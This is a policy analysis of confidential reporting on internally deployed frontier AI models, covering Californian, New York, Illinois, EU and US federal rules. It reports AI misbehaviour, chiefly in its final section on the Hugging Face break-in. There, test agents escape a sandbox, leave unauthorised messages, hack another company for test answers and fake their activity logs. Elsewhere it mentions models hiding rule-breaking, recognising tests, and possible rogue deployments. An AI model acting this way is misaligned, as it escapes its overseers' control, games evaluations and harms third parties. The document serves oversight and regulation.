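# Who Should Receive Confidential Reports on Dangerous AI Models Used Inside the Companies That Build Them

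## What do reports on internally deployed AI models contain, and why are they confidential?

Companies that build the most capable AI models use them for their own research and software development before selling them, and some models never go on sale. Laws passed in California and New York require the largest of these companies, which the laws call frontier developers, to report the risks of this internal use confidentially to a state body. European Union rules partly overlap with these laws. Who should read the reports depends on what they contain and on the harm that could follow if the wrong people read them.

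In a recent case, the American company Anthropic gave staff access to its model Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and safety, that early signs in training had worried it enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before staff could use the model widely. It had never held such a review before. When it announced the model, Anthropic gave access to only a small number of partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. A companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), reported heavy use of the model inside the company for coding and generating data. It also disclosed that Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing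 the model. Anthropic thought the errors posed no significant danger with this model, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for a more capable one.

Internal use can last longer than six weeks, and it may not end in a launch. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies that have to write these reports. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) describes an Anthropic model that staff use heavily and that the company does not plan to release.

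### Why internal use can be riskier than release

Internal deployment, or internal use, means making a model available for real work only inside the company that built it. This is close to the definition in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Read strictly, the word "only" excludes a model that the company sells but also uses to write training code for its next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts any model that does work shaping the developer's own research or infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can buy it. Delaney and colleagues extend the definition less far, to internal versions of released models that have extra abilities, wider access or weaker filters.

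Developers often use models internally with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. They train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add software that blocks harmful answers. For research, they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to spend money on the safety of a model no customer will see. Safeguards can also be missing by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not run on those conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the company's disclosure, says Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months.

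An internal research model may also be able to do things that a customer's chatbot cannot, such as start a training run or change the code that will train its successor. Anthropic listed six ways Mythos Preview might do serious harm from inside the company, including poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself to outside computers. The model did not have permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic said the model still had the opportunity to take most of the relevant actions, and that limits on its permissions could not by themselves rule out any of the six.

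When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals. A regulator cannot independently find out which systems exist, let alone what they can do.

Public release is still riskier than internal use in some respects, because it exposes a model to a very large number of strangers, some of them hostile, whereas internal users are employees on systems the company controls. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in early 2025 by the non-profit evaluator METR, argues that testing before release guards against malicious customers but does little to prevent theft, and nothing to stop staff from misusing a model, or the model itself from misbehaving, while it is still inside the company.

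METR also published the best outside estimate of the danger, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models' misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

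### Internal-use reports and incident reports

Companies file internal-use reports on a regular schedule, whether or not anything has happened. Each report describes how the company uses its models, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it. The suggested interval under California's law is three months. An incident report covers a single harmful or dangerous event. The deadline is 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, and 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice. In California and New York, it is 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

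The missing bioweapon filters illustrate why a regulator would want both incident reports and periodic reports. A company can only report an incident after someone notices it, and for eleven months nobody noticed that the filters were missing. If the company had been required to report periodically which filters ran on which traffic, someone there would at least have had a reason to check. Kwon and Casper make the general point that incident reports cover failures but leave out the ordinary operations that led to them, so a regulator who reads only those reports has no baseline to compare a failure with.

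Periodic reports have the opposite weakness, which is that they go out of date. Between one quarter and the next, staff may retrain an internal model daily, connect it to new tools and copy it into several variants. Delaney and colleagues say the regulator should get an update within 14 days if the model poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released and any part of the previous argument for its safety no longer holds. Otherwise the company waits for the quarterly report, which serves as a backstop in case many small changes have added up to a large one. The scheme is sensible, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own argument still holds. Kwon and Casper worry that a developer can call every single change immaterial and still have a quite different system in March from the one it assessed in January.

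### What an internal-use report would contain

The American laws require a summary of the company's risk assessment but give little detail about what it should contain. Delaney and colleagues propose a template that would suit the Californian, New York and European rules. The template centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe to use. The company has to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available systems already pose.

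The template covers two threats. The first is AI misbehaviour, where the model does harm on its own initiative. The second is insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse a model, tamper with it or steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers could run the model. For each threat, the company answers three questions borrowed from criminal investigation: whether the model or person could do the harm (means), whether they would want to (motive), and whether the company's controls would let them (opportunity).

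In the table below, the entries on AI misbehaviour summarise what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview. The entries on insiders, including their numbers, are invented, but they cover the types of evidence requested in the template.

| | AI misbehaviour | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | The model can do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. | Staff using the internal model scored 5% higher on a virology planning test than staff using the best public model. |
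| **Motive** | We found no dangerous long-term goals. The model sometimes breaks rules to finish a hard task, and earlier versions occasionally hid that they had. | All 60 people in high-risk roles passed background checks. We reviewed four this quarter for breaking security rules. |
| **Opportunity** | The model works as an autonomous agent across research, training and security. It cannot manage access controls. | Thirty people can use the version without safeguards. Copying the weights takes two approvals. Testers posing as bribed employees failed to get them out. |

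Each entry would draw on a good deal of evidence. To assess a model's means, Delaney and colleagues want its scores on public tests of AI research skill, the share of real engineering tasks it can solve in the company's own code, and how much of its reasoning it does in a form people can read. Motive is harder to assess. Companies can place a model in a "honeypot", a staged situation in which it seems to have an unwatched chance to misbehave, and they can log odd behaviour during ordinary work. But models sometimes behave well because they have recognised a test, so good results are limited evidence. On opportunity, a report should give the share of model-written code that goes into live systems without human review, the fraction of known bad behaviour that the monitors catch, and how often they raise false alarms.

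Of the three kinds of argument, the claim that a model lacks the capability to do harm is the most likely to fail as models improve. Arguments that it lacks the opportunity hold up only if the company keeps testing its own controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the end, because a sufficiently capable and widely used model will have both the means and the opportunity. This is a problem for the reports' readers, because the evidence about motive is the weakest of the three.

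Charnock and colleagues approach the job as a questionnaire. Their questions fall under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and several ask for figures that would be easy to compare between companies, such as the share of internal computing that goes to internal models. If a company will answer only four questions, they would choose these:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and what it plans to do on seeing them
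- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures are in place
- what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

The questionnaire covers insiders much more briefly than the template by Delaney and colleagues, mostly in a question about who has access. Both proposals call for a report after any significant change and otherwise about every three months, but they require different levels of expertise from the reader. An official with modest training could compare several companies' answers to the questionnaire and notice an unusual one. A safety case requires a reader who can find the flaw in an argument written by people who know the model far better. It helps that Delaney and colleagues ask companies to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out,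 but they acknowledge that the value of the reports still depends on the regulator's ability to assess them.

### What secrecy protects

The most obvious reason for confidentiality is to protect trade secrets. A report that reveals how much computing power goes to internal models, or which training steps those models now carry out, gives competitors insight into the company's strategy and perhaps into a new model long before launch. Charnock and colleagues also worry that news of one company shifting its computing power towards automated research might push others to do the same.

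Security is another reason for confidentiality, because a full account of how a company monitors its models also shows what the monitors miss. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call internal models a prime target for theft and sabotage, including by nation-states, and think the industry's present defences are probably not good enough. Delaney and colleagues also mention that a misbehaving model that came across the report could learn from it how to avoid detection.

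Some passages are dangerous to publish because they reveal a model's abilities. Anthropic removed text from its *Alignment Risk Update* where it expected publication to raise the risk of misuse. METR generally favours openness but accepts that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection. It compares this to software flaws, which responsible researchers do not announce immediately.

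The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is harder to assess. A company that must publish whatever it finds may look less hard for problems, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers who promise confidentiality get more open cooperation. But Anthropic's 186-page public risk report of August 2026 contained a good deal that embarrassed the company, including the missing filters. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was surprised that the company chose to disclose so much, and took the report as mildly good news, presuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". One company's behaviour doesn't show how others would act. Companies also have an incentive to write blandly in confidential reports, because they may fear a regulator's fine as much as bad publicity.

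Companies may need to keep less secret than they would say, at least about AI misbehaviour. In 2025 Anthropic let METR compare the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models with the version it meant to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the cuts relatively small and on balance justified. They covered, for example, how the company filters training data and how its models differ between generations.

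### What secrecy costs

The same review is the best evidence of what a company loses when no outsider checks its work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report was overconfident in places, especially about whether the model could pursue a bad aim without spelling it out in its written reasoning. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, because Anthropic had fixed many of them. Later, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. An official who received only a summary saying the risk was very low would have no way to know that.

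The American laws require summaries. Kwon and Casper object that regulators must trust the company's description, since they have neither the underlying data nor an independent way to check it. Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because false statements in a written record can be discovered later. I find this argument only partly reassuring.

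Someone has to compare a report with the facts to discover false statements in it, and when the report is confidential, only the recipient can do this.

Voluntary outside checks fill part of the gap. In its exercise with the four companies, METR had unusual access and could publish without their approval. But any company could have withdrawn silently partway through, all of them could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected how hard it pushed. A government body with legal powers does not depend on the companies' goodwill in the same way.

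### Why insider threats get a separate annex

Delaney and colleagues would split the report in two. The part on AI misbehaviour is suitable for a public summary, with redactions. The part on insiders would go to the regulator as a separate confidential annex, because details of access rules, vetting procedures and monitoring methods would show a malicious employee how to evade them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into their systems.

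A separate annex also lets the recipient control who sees each part of the report. An expert on model behaviour can study the safety case without learning how many people have access to the weights, and the recipient can limit the annex to the few people who need it for their work, a rule known as need to know. Delaney and colleagues say that confidentiality alone is generally no reason to withhold important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to ask for it, so they do not intend the annex to keep information from the regulator. The most sensitive pages therefore go from a company that routinely protects such information to a public office that may have less practice doing so.

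### Four tests for a recipient

Any body that might receive these reports faces four tests. One is understanding, which means having the staff, skills, tools and money to judge whether a report is complete and correct. This includes judging a safety case whose weakest point may be a survey of 16 people. Another is secrecy, which depends on whether the body can keep the report from thieves, competitors and its own insiders, and whether the law protects the report from public-records requests.

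Sharing covers who else the recipient may show the report to. A health agency might be the right reader for a passage on biological weapons, and a cybersecurity agency for one on stolen model weights, but each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. Follow-up covers what the recipient can do about an alarming report: ask questions, demand documents, inspect, impose a fine, or order the company to restrict or stop using the model.

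## Who receives these reports today?

As of December 2026, the only government body in the United States with a legal right to regular reports on internal use is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Illinois's emergency management agency and a new office inside New York's financial regulator will gain the same right on 1 January 2027. In Europe, companies report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, but it is unclear whether they must report on a model used only inside the company. The US federal government has a voluntary arrangement for examining models shortly before release, under an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026.

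| | Recipient | Regular reports | Incident reports | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Cal OES | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Same summary every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Within 72 hours | January 2027 |
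| Illinois (SB 315) | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Same summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Within 72 hours, with a copy to the Attorney General | January 2027, some duties 2028 |
| European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) | European AI Office | Report on each model placed on the market, updated after material changes | Within 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |
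| US federal (Executive Order 14409) | Group led by the National Security Agency | None known; voluntary access to models up to 30 days before release | No process for public reports | June 2026 |

### Which companies have to file

The three state laws share most of their wording. They count a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including any later rounds of training. Every developer of such a model must report incidents. Only a "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

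A revenue test is poorly suited to internal use. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would owe no summaries unless an affiliated company's sales put it over the threshold, even though all its use would be internal. California's legislature partly anticipated this problem. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

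The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes the three states' definitions as virtually identical.

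### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Companies file internal-use summaries and incident reports through a secure web portal, which the state's cybersecurity centre describes on the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents.

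A large developer has to send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The word "any" means that the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and this sentence does not oblige it to make one. The pressure to do so comes from another part of the act, which requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. A company's own framework therefore largely determines how often it has something to summarise.

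The developer also has a good deal of control over the timing. Summaries are due every three months by default, but the developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing, and it does not need the agency's approval. An official who thought yearly summaries were too infrequent would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable.

It is also unclear how closely officials will read the summaries. In California's code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack in May 2026, Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but there is no equivalent duty to review internal-use summaries. The review rules in New York and Illinois have the same omission. Officials in all three states can read the summaries, and presumably will, but these rules do not require it. The anonymised annual report that Cal OES must send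 to the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027 covers only incidents, so it excludes the summaries. The equivalent reports in New York, from 2028, and Illinois, from 2029, may include anything the recipient of the summaries considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so officials there could describe what they had learned from them.

California's secrecy rules are strict as written. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Both those reports and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

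The incident form requires much less information than the internal-use template that Delaney and colleagues proposed. A company must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use, all of which could fit in a paragraph. Companies send the 24-hour report on a life-threatening incident to whichever authority suits the case, such as the police or a public safety agency, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about these emergencies.

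The definition of an incident is narrow. The New York and Illinois acts, which follow California's wording closely, recognise four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

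The first three require actual harm. If thieves copied a company's most capable model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the company would not have to report the theft as an incident. Anthropic would not have had to report its missing bioweapon filters either, unless their absence had harmed someone. Most near misses would reach a state official only if the company chose to mention them or they appeared in a periodic summary that nobody is required to review.

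California may soon change these rules. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. In September, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed later that month. Its preamble cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols.

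The order led to recommendations on 18 November, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises. They would expand incident reporting, let the state order an emergency shutdown, and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The testing proposal matters most for internal models, because someone outside the company would examine a model before its release. None of the recommendations is law yet.

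Even the present act leaves many choices to officials. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists among them which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. The report presents SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and government bodies checking their claims. The summaries can serve that purpose even if Cal OES never acts on one, but officials would still have to read them and compare them over time.

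### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version in March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise regulates banks and insurers. The office reports to the head of the department, and the large developers share its costs.

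The office has somewhat stronger powers over filing than Cal OES. A developer needs the office's approval to depart from the three-month schedule. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts when the company determines that one has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot postpone the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute when the period began.

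New York also requires large developers to register. From January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The statement lists the company's business names, addresses and major owners, along with three people who will answer official questions. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. California has no register, so Cal OES has to work out which companies must report to it.

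The office can write further rules. It may ask for more information after an incident and consider additional reporting requirements where it judges that they would improve safety and transparency. The rulemaking clause could be the most useful in the act, because officials could use it to specify what a summary must contain without waiting for the legislature.

New York's wording on secrecy is a little looser. The office must take "all reasonable precautions", where California and Illinois require "all necessary" ones, and it must limit access to staff "authorized to know", with no mention of a specific need. The public-records exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It protects assessments of internal use made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. California's equivalent exemption cites the correct section, so New York's drafters may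 have copied the structure without updating the number. A court would probably follow the legislature's evident intention, but a journalist or competitor could still argue the point. The state could easily avoid the dispute by correcting the number.

### Illinois

The most recent of the three laws is Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers send their internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. Incident reports go to both that agency and the state's Attorney General, and both must review them. Both must also restrict internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know.

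Illinois requires companies to register from 1 January 2027 and renew every year. The act sets no separate start date for the summaries, so the duty to send them presumably begins when the act takes effect, also on 1 January 2027. But large developers do not need a published safety framework under Illinois law until 1 January 2028. So for the first year, Illinois will require summaries of "any assessment" from companies that it does not yet require to have a plan for making assessments. This will make little practical difference to companies that already follow a framework under California's law.

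From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following the rules, including the rule on internal-use summaries. The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may insist that the auditor read sensitive papers on its premises and take no copies. The state officials who receive the summaries have less access than the auditor. The company sends the agency and the Attorney General a redacted copy of the audit report, and even if they ask for access, it may keep the redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

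Unlike New York, Illinois also protects staff who report dangers. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the agency or the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California's law has similar protections.

A company that is covered by all three laws and keeps to the default schedule will file twelve summaries a year, four in each state. The states may receive nearly identical documents. Three offices will each have to protect the same secrets and find people who can understand them.

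Companies may eventually be able to report incidents under a federal rule instead of state rules. In California, New York and Illinois, the office that receives the reports can designate a federal rule as a substitute if its incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A company that chose the federal rule would no longer have to send incident reports to Cal OES in California, but in New York it would still have to send copies to the state office at the same time as the federal authorities. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. In California and New York the substitution applies only to incidents, so companies would still have to send the states their internal-use summaries.

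### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", for which the computing threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Kwon and Casper distinguish three kinds of document that it requires:

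- a Safety and Security Framework, which describes the company's procedures in general terms
- a Model Report on each model, with detailed evaluation results and a description of what the model can do
- a report on any serious incident

Model Reports are much closer than the American summaries to the safety case that Delaney and colleagues want. A company must update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has access to more tools or more computing power for each answer. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep such information confidential.

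The code requires a Model Report when a company places a model on the market. The main legal dispute about the European rules is whether a purely internal model can count as being on the market.

Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most internal models in real use. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts "into service", a phrase it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. The rules for general-purpose models mention only placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the act's articles, a model should count as placed on the market if the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model normally needs tools, permissions and connections to other software to do useful work inside a company, and these would make it part of a system.

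Recital 97 also contains the best argument against this reading. According to the recital, the rules for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception would probably cover a model that sorts a company's internal documents. It is harder to tell whether it covers a model that writes the training code for the company's next commercial model, because that work is arguably essential to a future product, even though no customer ever uses the model that does it.

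The act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption was meant for systems such as models built to study safety, and should not cover those used to speed up the development of a commercial product. Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. If internal use already counts as putting a system into service, this exemption ends when staff start relying on the system. These readings are reasonable, but Kwon and Casper acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the boundaries of the exemptions.

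Their account of what the AI Office receives is hard to reconcile with their argument about scope. They say that for models used only internally, regulators mainly get the general framework, because the code ties Model Reports to market placement. But if Recital 97 treats most internal models as placed on the market, companies should owe Model Reports on those too. An official who accepted this broad reading could ask for a report, but a company that preferred the narrow reading could decline and would have a respectable argument.

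Serious incidents are less contentious. Companies must report them throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model. These incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a major theft of model weights would probably qualify even if nobody was hurt. An American company could therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft that it did not have to report to California as an incident.

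### The federal government

Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", told a group led by the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, to develop a framework for examining models before release. Companies would give the government access for up to 30 days. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion article by an AI policy consultant, points out that companies take part voluntarily, because an executive order cannot create mandatory rules without an existing law behind it. By its own terms, the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

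Companies may feel less free than this suggests. De Mooy thinks they have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In the weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks before its wider release.

Outsiders know little about how the process works because the White House has kept the framework secret. Axios' *Scoop*, published in September 2026, described an early-August meeting at which officials showed companies the final document but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies were essentially working from memory. Sources told Axios they still did not know how to contact the government about a model, who would review it, or exactly which models the framework covered. They also said the document had no process for publicly reporting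 incidents that advanced models cause before release. De Mooy adds that the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

The government can make its review process public while keeping details about the models secret. De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some technical tests, but argues that it could still publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, the time limits and the possible outcomes. US export control officials have similarly published the technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware for decades while keeping their assessment methods secret. Under the state laws, too, anyone can read the filing rules and find out which office receives the reports, even though the reports themselves are confidential.

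The federal framework gives officials access to a working model, so they can run their own tests, which no state recipient can do with a summary. But these tests will not show how many employees can use the model without safeguards, what permissions it has inside the company, or how much of the code it writes goes into use without human review. Those facts are the main reason for having internal-use reports. The framework's emphasis on release also excludes any model that the company never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's "Model 2".

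Congress has considered other recipients. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed any law on how companies should report AI incidents.

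### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined the European rules, the California and New York laws and the Department of Energy bill in January 2026, before the Illinois law and the executive order. They found three recurring gaps: unclear scope, checks that happen too rarely for systems that keep changing, and a lack of information that regulators can obtain for themselves. The newer rules have the same gaps, although Illinois has partly addressed the third.

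The state laws require a large developer's framework to explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, but none of them defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees using the model, the number of hours it runs, or how much the company depends on its work. One reason to leave it undefined is that a strict definition could burden harmless experiments, because when a model helps with a company's research, staff are using it for real work and developing it at the same time. But without a definition, the company decides what counts as extensive use. New York's office could use its rule-making power to offer at least some examples. The New York act also applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in that state.

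Claude Mythos Preview was first used internally six weeks before it was announced. On a quarterly schedule, a gap that long is slightly more likely than not to fall entirely between two reports, so Cal OES could read about the model in the newspapers before receiving a summary that covered its internal use. The federal 30-day review could also start too late. If it had ended on the day Mythos Preview was announced, it would have begun 12 days after staff got access. For GPT-4, it would have missed roughly the first five of six months of internal use.

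Shorter intervals would solve only part of the problem. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model may never have a clear moment of deployment, because staff try it on a few tasks, come to rely on it and gradually give it more permissions. The European code's rule on material changes handles this better than fixed dates do, but the company judges whether a change must be reported, as it would with the 14-day updates that Delaney and colleagues propose. A more robust system, which no current channel uses, would combine fixed dates, so that the company cannot put off reporting indefinitely, with extra reports after changes that the regulator has defined in advance, such as giving a model permission to start training runs.

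The lack of independent information is the most serious gap, because it makes the other two hard to detect. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in the Department of Energy bill. Officials could demand almost anything from a covered developer, but they would first need to know that the developer had a model powerful enough to be covered, and they would have no sign of a model used only internally. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, would also have no effect on a company that used its model only internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

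Registration solves part of this problem. From January, officials in New York and Illinois will know which large developers operate in their states and whom to call, but not which models those companies have. None of the three state laws requires a list of internal models, and a summary of "any assessment" could leave out a model the company had not assessed. A recipient could deal with this with little effort by asking each company every quarter to name all the frontier models its staff had used and say which of them the summary covered. A company might answer falsely, but the laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a specific answer is easier to prove false than a vague summary.

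## What did the Hugging Face break-in show about the present rules?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. The law mainly covers incidents that have already harmed someone, and the break-in injured nobody.

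### What happened

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, and the operation left more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

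On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. They got out and searched for the answers to the test, some of which they expected to find at Hugging Face. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

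OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, disclosed two months of warning signs. Agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents had reached the internet when they should not have. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They fixed the flaws they had found and testing resumed. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the company connected the two events the next day.

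OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The news prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases of its models getting into real organisations' systems. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, Anthropic would have had no reason to look unless the agency had passed on a warning. Meta has disclosed a similar incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how many other companies had kept such events to themselves.

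### Whether the law required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident to the break-in and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

Three of the four categories in the definition require actual harm. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to rebuild part of its systems, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic.

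The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions, and that the agents may just have used every available means to finish the task. The public also didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Stronger evidence came on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent investigation. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the investigation found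 agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is a fairly clear way of getting around monitoring.

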